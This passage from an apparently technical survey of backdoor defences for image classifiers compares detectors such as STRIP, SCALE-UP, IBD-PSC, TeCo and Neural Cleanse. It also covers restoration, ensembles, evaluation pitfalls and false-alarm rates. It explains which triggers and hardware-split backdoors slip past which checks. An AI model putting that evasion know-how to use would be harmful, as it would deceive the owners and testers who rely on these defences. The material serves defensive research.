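| Patch prepared for changes in position and size | 0.971 |
| Patch in a clean-label attack | 0.941 |
| Universal adversarial perturbation used as a trigger | 0.671 |
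| ISSBA, a hidden string fitted to each image | 0.498 |
| WaNet, a slight warp | 0.475 |

A solid patch is still recognisable after blending, but a warp consists of small shifts in the image's own edges. Blending fades those edges and covers them with unwarped edges from another picture. This probably explains why STRIP does no better than guessing on WaNet.

### Amplifying the image or the model

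Guo and colleagues brighten the image instead of mixing it with others. With pixel values from 0 to 1, they multiply every value by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 and cap the results at 1. If $S$ is this set of multipliers, the score is the share of brightened copies that keep the original label:

$$\text{SPC}(x) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{n \in S} \mathbb{1}\big[F(\min(nx, 1)) = F(x)\big]$$

If four of the five copies keep the label, the score is 0.8. A high score suggests a trigger. The basic version needs only the model's labels, so a customer of a cloud service could use it without access to the weights or any clean images.

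Multiplying pixel values by 11 turns every value above 0.09 into 1, which destroys most of the detail in an ordinary photograph. In Guo and colleagues' experiments with the BadNets patch and ISSBA, a backdoored model became less confident about clean images as they got brighter, but its confidence about triggered images stayed fairly steady. A clean model became less confident about both.

Guo and colleagues also give a mathematical explanation, but it replaces the network with a simpler kind of model and assumes that the number of poisoned examples approaches the number of clean ones. It therefore offers little assurance about a backdoor planted by poisoning 1% of the data. The models in the experiments were also easy cases, trained on enough poisoned images to reach an attack success rate of at least 99%.

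Clean images from some classes also keep their predicted labels when brightened, which causes false alarms. A second version of SCALE-UP can correct for this if the defender has a few clean images from each class. *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) reports that SCALE-UP didn't detect a backdoor built into the network's architecture. The scores were similar with and without the trigger, though the comparison used only 20 images from one class.

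*IBD-PSC* (2024) amplifies the model instead of the image. Many image networks have batch normalisation layers, which rescale an internal value $a$ to

$$\gamma\,\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the value's usual mean and standard deviation, and training sets $\gamma$ and $\beta$. The method amplifies these parameters in selected layers and runs the image again. The model's confidence stays much more uniform on triggered images than on clean ones. The defender needs access to the weights, and the network must have layers of this kind.

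The IBD-PSC paper reports tests on thirteen attacks. Amgain and colleagues also tested IBD-PSC on DFBA, an attack that edits a model's weights so that a small square activates the backdoor. IBD-PSC caught every triggered image on six combinations of network and dataset, with AUROCs between 0.98 and 1.0. But its false-alarm rate ranged from 0.58% on ImageNet to 10.15% on one CIFAR-10 network, a difference that the AUROC barely reflects.

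### Damaging the image in fifteen ways

Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) noticed that noise, blur and other damage affect clean images in roughly similar ways, while a trigger may survive some kinds of damage and fail at once under others. Their method, TeCo, described in *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*, applies 15 kinds of damage to an image at five levels of severity. For each kind, it records the first level at which the label changes, or 6 if the label never changes. The score is the standard deviation of these 15 numbers.

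In a shorter example with five kinds of damage, a clean image whose label changes at levels 3, 3, 4, 3 and 4 has a standard deviation of 0.49. A triggered image with levels 1, 6, 6, 2 and 6 has a standard deviation of 2.23.

TeCo needs only the model's predicted labels and assumes nothing about what the trigger looks like. Liu and colleagues tested it on seven attacks, including WaNet, Input-Aware and blended images, with five datasets and four networks. They report an AUROC about 10% higher than that of competing methods. They poisoned 10% of the training data in every attack, so the test doesn't show how TeCo performs on weaker backdoors. TeCo is also slower than the other methods because it may need 75 damaged copies of each image, while SCALE-UP needs five.

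TeCo's score might not distinguish a trigger from ordinary objects if image damage affects both in much the same way. In the face recognition experiments by Wenger and colleagues, for example, blur and noise reduced the success of some small worn objects used as triggers at about the same rate as they reduced ordinary accuracy.

### Restoring the input

If damaging a trigger can disable the backdoor, a system could alter every image slightly before the model receives it. Blurring and JPEG compression, for example, can erase a faint high-frequency pattern. Generative reconstruction is a more elaborate method. A network trained on clean images compresses the input, or partly obscures it with noise, and then generates a new image from what remains. The new image tends to lose details that are unusual in ordinary pictures.

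Restoration works if the trigger is more fragile than the content the model needs. In physical-world tests by Li and colleagues, shrinking the image slightly almost disabled the BadNets patch with little loss of accuracy on clean images, but it had no effect on a patch that the attacker had prepared to withstand shrinking. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work that similarly found that some image transformations weaken a backdoor and others don't. When the trigger is a mug or a pair of sunglasses, it is part of the scene, so a good reconstruction ought to preserve it.

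Restoration alters every input, so it can cause errors on clean images too. If it lowers clean accuracy by one percentage point, it causes about 10,000 extra errors in a million clean images. Stronger blurring removes more triggers but also more of the texture and small print that the model needs. A system can reduce these errors by keeping the model's answer to the original image and using the restored image only as a check. If the two answers differ, a person can look at the image. Restoration then becomes a form of detection, and the errors it introduces on clean images lead to false alarms instead of wrong answers.

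### Reconstructing a trigger before use

A tester can also search the model for a trigger before anyone uses it. Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and co-authors published in 2019, relies on the trigger being small. For each class $t$, it looks for a pattern $p$ and an opacity mask $m$ that move clean images into that class while covering as little of them as possible:

$$\min_{m,\,p}\; \sum_x \mathcal{L}\big(F((1-m)x + mp),\, t\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

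The first term is small when the pattern works, and the second adds up the opacity of the mask. Suppose a patch has to cover at least 60 pixels to make the model classify arbitrary pictures as cats, trucks or ships, but only 9 to make it classify them as airplanes. "Airplane" is then an outlier and probably the attacker's target. Nguyen and Tran ran this kind of patch search on WaNet.

The search has to run for every class, which takes more than eight days on a model with 250 classes, according to Yu and colleagues. Their own scan of a model's final-layer weights takes about a millisecond. Gao and colleagues add that Neural Cleanse can miss large triggers and stops working when more than about 37% of the classes have their own triggers, because a backdoored class is then no longer unusual. No efficient search could find a working trigger for a backdoor that checks digital signatures.

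A reconstructed pattern often looks like scattered noise, which makes it hard to tell what physical object would trigger the backdoor. In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, Raj, Pal and Arora use such a pattern to search for accessories that could act as triggers. They first compute a pattern that makes the model assign faces to the target class, penalizing patterns that cover many pixels or have many edges. They then compare it with pictures of 50 accessories, such as sunglasses, hats and false moustaches. For each accessory, they find the position and size that best match the pattern, paste the accessory onto clean faces, and measure how often the model predicts the target class.

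They trained 50 backdoored networks, each with one accessory as its trigger. The comparison pictures showed similar accessories but not the exact ones used in training. The method listed an object of the right type and colour among its top five for 74% of the networks, compared with 56% for trying every object at many positions. With 101 unrelated objects added to the collection, the figures fell to 68% and 38%. When the trigger was a pair of objects, such as a hat and a bow tie, the method's figure fell to 20%.

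In that test, the method was given information about which networks had backdoors and which name was the target. Raj and colleagues also used it to distinguish 10 backdoored networks from 10 clean ones. At their chosen threshold, it detected 94% of the backdoored networks but flagged half of the clean ones. They interpret the high false-positive rate as a sign that the method finds unintended backdoors. By the definition used here, those are accidental cues and not evidence of tampering, though an owner would still want to know about them.

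### When the model doesn't contain the whole backdoor

All these tests assume that the defender is examining the system that gives the wrong answer. HAMLOCK breaks this assumption because the altered model only signals that the trigger is present, and a malicious chip changes the answer. Amgain and colleagues ran four input detectors on it. IBD-PSC and TED use the model's internal values, while STRIP and BBCaL use only inputs and outputs. These are the ranges of AUROC across networks and datasets:

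| Detector | DFBA, ordinary backdoor | HAMLOCK, model alone | HAMLOCK, with the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBD-PSC | 0.98–1.00 | 0.47–0.50 | not tested |
| TED | 0.89–0.99 | 0.47–0.51 | not tested |
| STRIP | 0.48–0.63 | 0.47–0.60 | 0.45–0.52 |
| BBCaL | 0.40–0.50 | 0.49–0.58 | 0.37–0.60 |

We should expect the near-chance results for IBD-PSC and TED, because the model alone labels the triggered images correctly. The results confirm that testing the model file is useless against this attack, but they don't show whether the same detectors would fail on the finished device. Amgain and colleagues consider running them on the device impractical because a customer can't easily read a model's internal values from a finished chip.

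STRIP and BBCaL did no better on the chip, but they also failed on DFBA, an ordinary backdoor, so their results don't show that dividing the backdoor made it harder to detect. Although STRIP had detected the BadNets patch almost perfectly, it probably failed here because DFBA and the simplest version of HAMLOCK use a neuron tuned to a particular square, and STRIP's blending changes the square's pixels. A network that learns a patch from thousands of poisoned pictures may accept a rougher match.

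Of the same tools, only IBD-PSC and TED catch an ordinary backdoor with this square almost every time, although Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* reports that they all do. Neural Cleanse and MNTD, which examine whole models, detected neither HAMLOCK nor DFBA in any trial. Amgain and colleagues attribute the HAMLOCK result to the model never giving a wrong answer, but DFBA does give wrong answers, so this can't be the whole explanation.

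The tester has to examine HAMLOCK's model and chip together, as with BadBone's model and pixel frame. Swarup Bhunia, a co-author of the HAMLOCK paper, told Help Net Security that a defence could check the manufactured chip for added circuits and monitor the model's internal behaviour while it runs.

### Hardening and ensembles

Hardening usually means retraining a suspicious model on clean data or pruning neurons that clean inputs rarely use. This can disable the original trigger, although other triggers may still work. HAMLOCK's attack success rate was still 100% after retraining and pruning, even when the defender had examples of the actual trigger. Retraining had no errors to correct because the model already labelled those examples correctly. Amgain and colleagues describe the attack as evading defences without being adapted to them, but they adjusted it before the pruning test.

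An ensemble compares the unmodified suspect model with others. Suppose three models vote, one has a backdoor, and the two clean ones are each right on 95% of triggered images. If their errors are independent, both are right on about 90% of those images and outvote the third. The vote gives no protection if all three models were trained on the same poisoned dataset. To defend against HAMLOCK, the models would also have to run on different hardware. Repeating a sample of the chip's work on an ordinary computer and comparing the answers would take fewer resources, but it would miss a trigger that appears only outside the sample.

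### How researchers test defences

*BackdoorBench* (2024) warns that differences in experimental settings have led to unfair comparisons and even false conclusions. Its researchers ran 11,492 attack-defence pairings under common conditions, using four networks, four datasets and five poisoning rates. Without common conditions, results such as STRIP's miss rates on fixed patches and TeCo's AUROC on seven attacks don't show which method is better.

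Defences also differ in what they require. *SoK* (2025), a survey of 183 papers on backdoor defences, recorded what each defender had to know about the model and the trigger, and whether the defence needed extra data or models. STRIP needs clean images and the model's probabilities, SCALE-UP can work from labels alone, and IBD-PSC needs the weights. Someone who can only access a model through a website therefore can't use IBD-PSC, even if it scores higher.

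Tajalli and colleagues compared results from ten defences on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. Whether a defence worked depended on the attack, especially on whether it left the kind of trace the defence targets. The performance of methods that reconstruct triggers was most closely related to how much the trigger changes the image, while the performance of pruning and repair was related to traces in the weights. Evading one defence is therefore poor evidence that a trigger is hard to detect in general.

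Tajalli and colleagues also point out that a backdoor that hardly worked to begin with can look easy to remove. A defence that cuts the attack success rate from 20% to 5% has achieved less than one that cuts it from 99% to 5%, but a table of final rates would show no difference between them. Testing only very strong backdoors, as in the experiments behind SCALE-UP and TeCo, creates the opposite problem, because a real attacker might accept a lower success rate to make the backdoor harder to detect.

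Another weakness is the small number of clean test images. A detector that raises no false alarms on 2,000 clean images could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as about 0.15% (at 95% confidence), which would mean about 1,500 false alarms in a million clean inputs.

### Rare triggers and false alarms

Laboratory tests often use equal numbers of clean and triggered images. In a deployed system, triggered inputs are probably very rare. Suppose a million inputs include 100 with the trigger, and a detector catches 95% of them with a false-alarm rate of 1%:

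| | Inputs | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered | 100 | 95 |
| Clean | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,094 |

Only about one alarm in 106 is real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about 0.01%. On the CIFAR-10 network where IBD-PSC caught every triggered image with a false-alarm rate of 10.15%, the same traffic would produce more than 100,000 alarms. If the system refused every flagged input, it would turn away far more ordinary users than attackers.

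Checking flagged inputs with a second detector can reduce false alarms. If the second detector has the same accuracy as the first and its errors are independent, the two jointly flag about 90 triggered inputs and 100 clean ones, so almost half of the joint alarms are real. In practice, the improvement would be smaller because the errors would overlap. An odd photograph, for example, may cause errors in both.

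The predicted labels are also useful evidence. If the false alarms are spread evenly over ten classes, each class gets about 1,000, and the target class gets another 95, which is about three times the usual random variation. With 1,000 classes, each would get about ten false alarms, and 95 extra in one class would be obvious. Guo and colleagues found that some clean classes naturally have higher scores than others, so the defender would need to know the normal number of false alarms for each class. A person could then look through the flagged images in the suspicious class and might notice the same sticker in many of them.

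The right response to a suspicious input also depends on the consequences of a mistake. If a detector flags 1% of people at a secure door, asking them to show a card is tolerable, and the check stops a flagged intruder in sunglasses even if nobody realizes that the sunglasses were the trigger. A self-driving car can't rely on a person to check one road sign in every hundred, but it can compare a flagged sign with its map.
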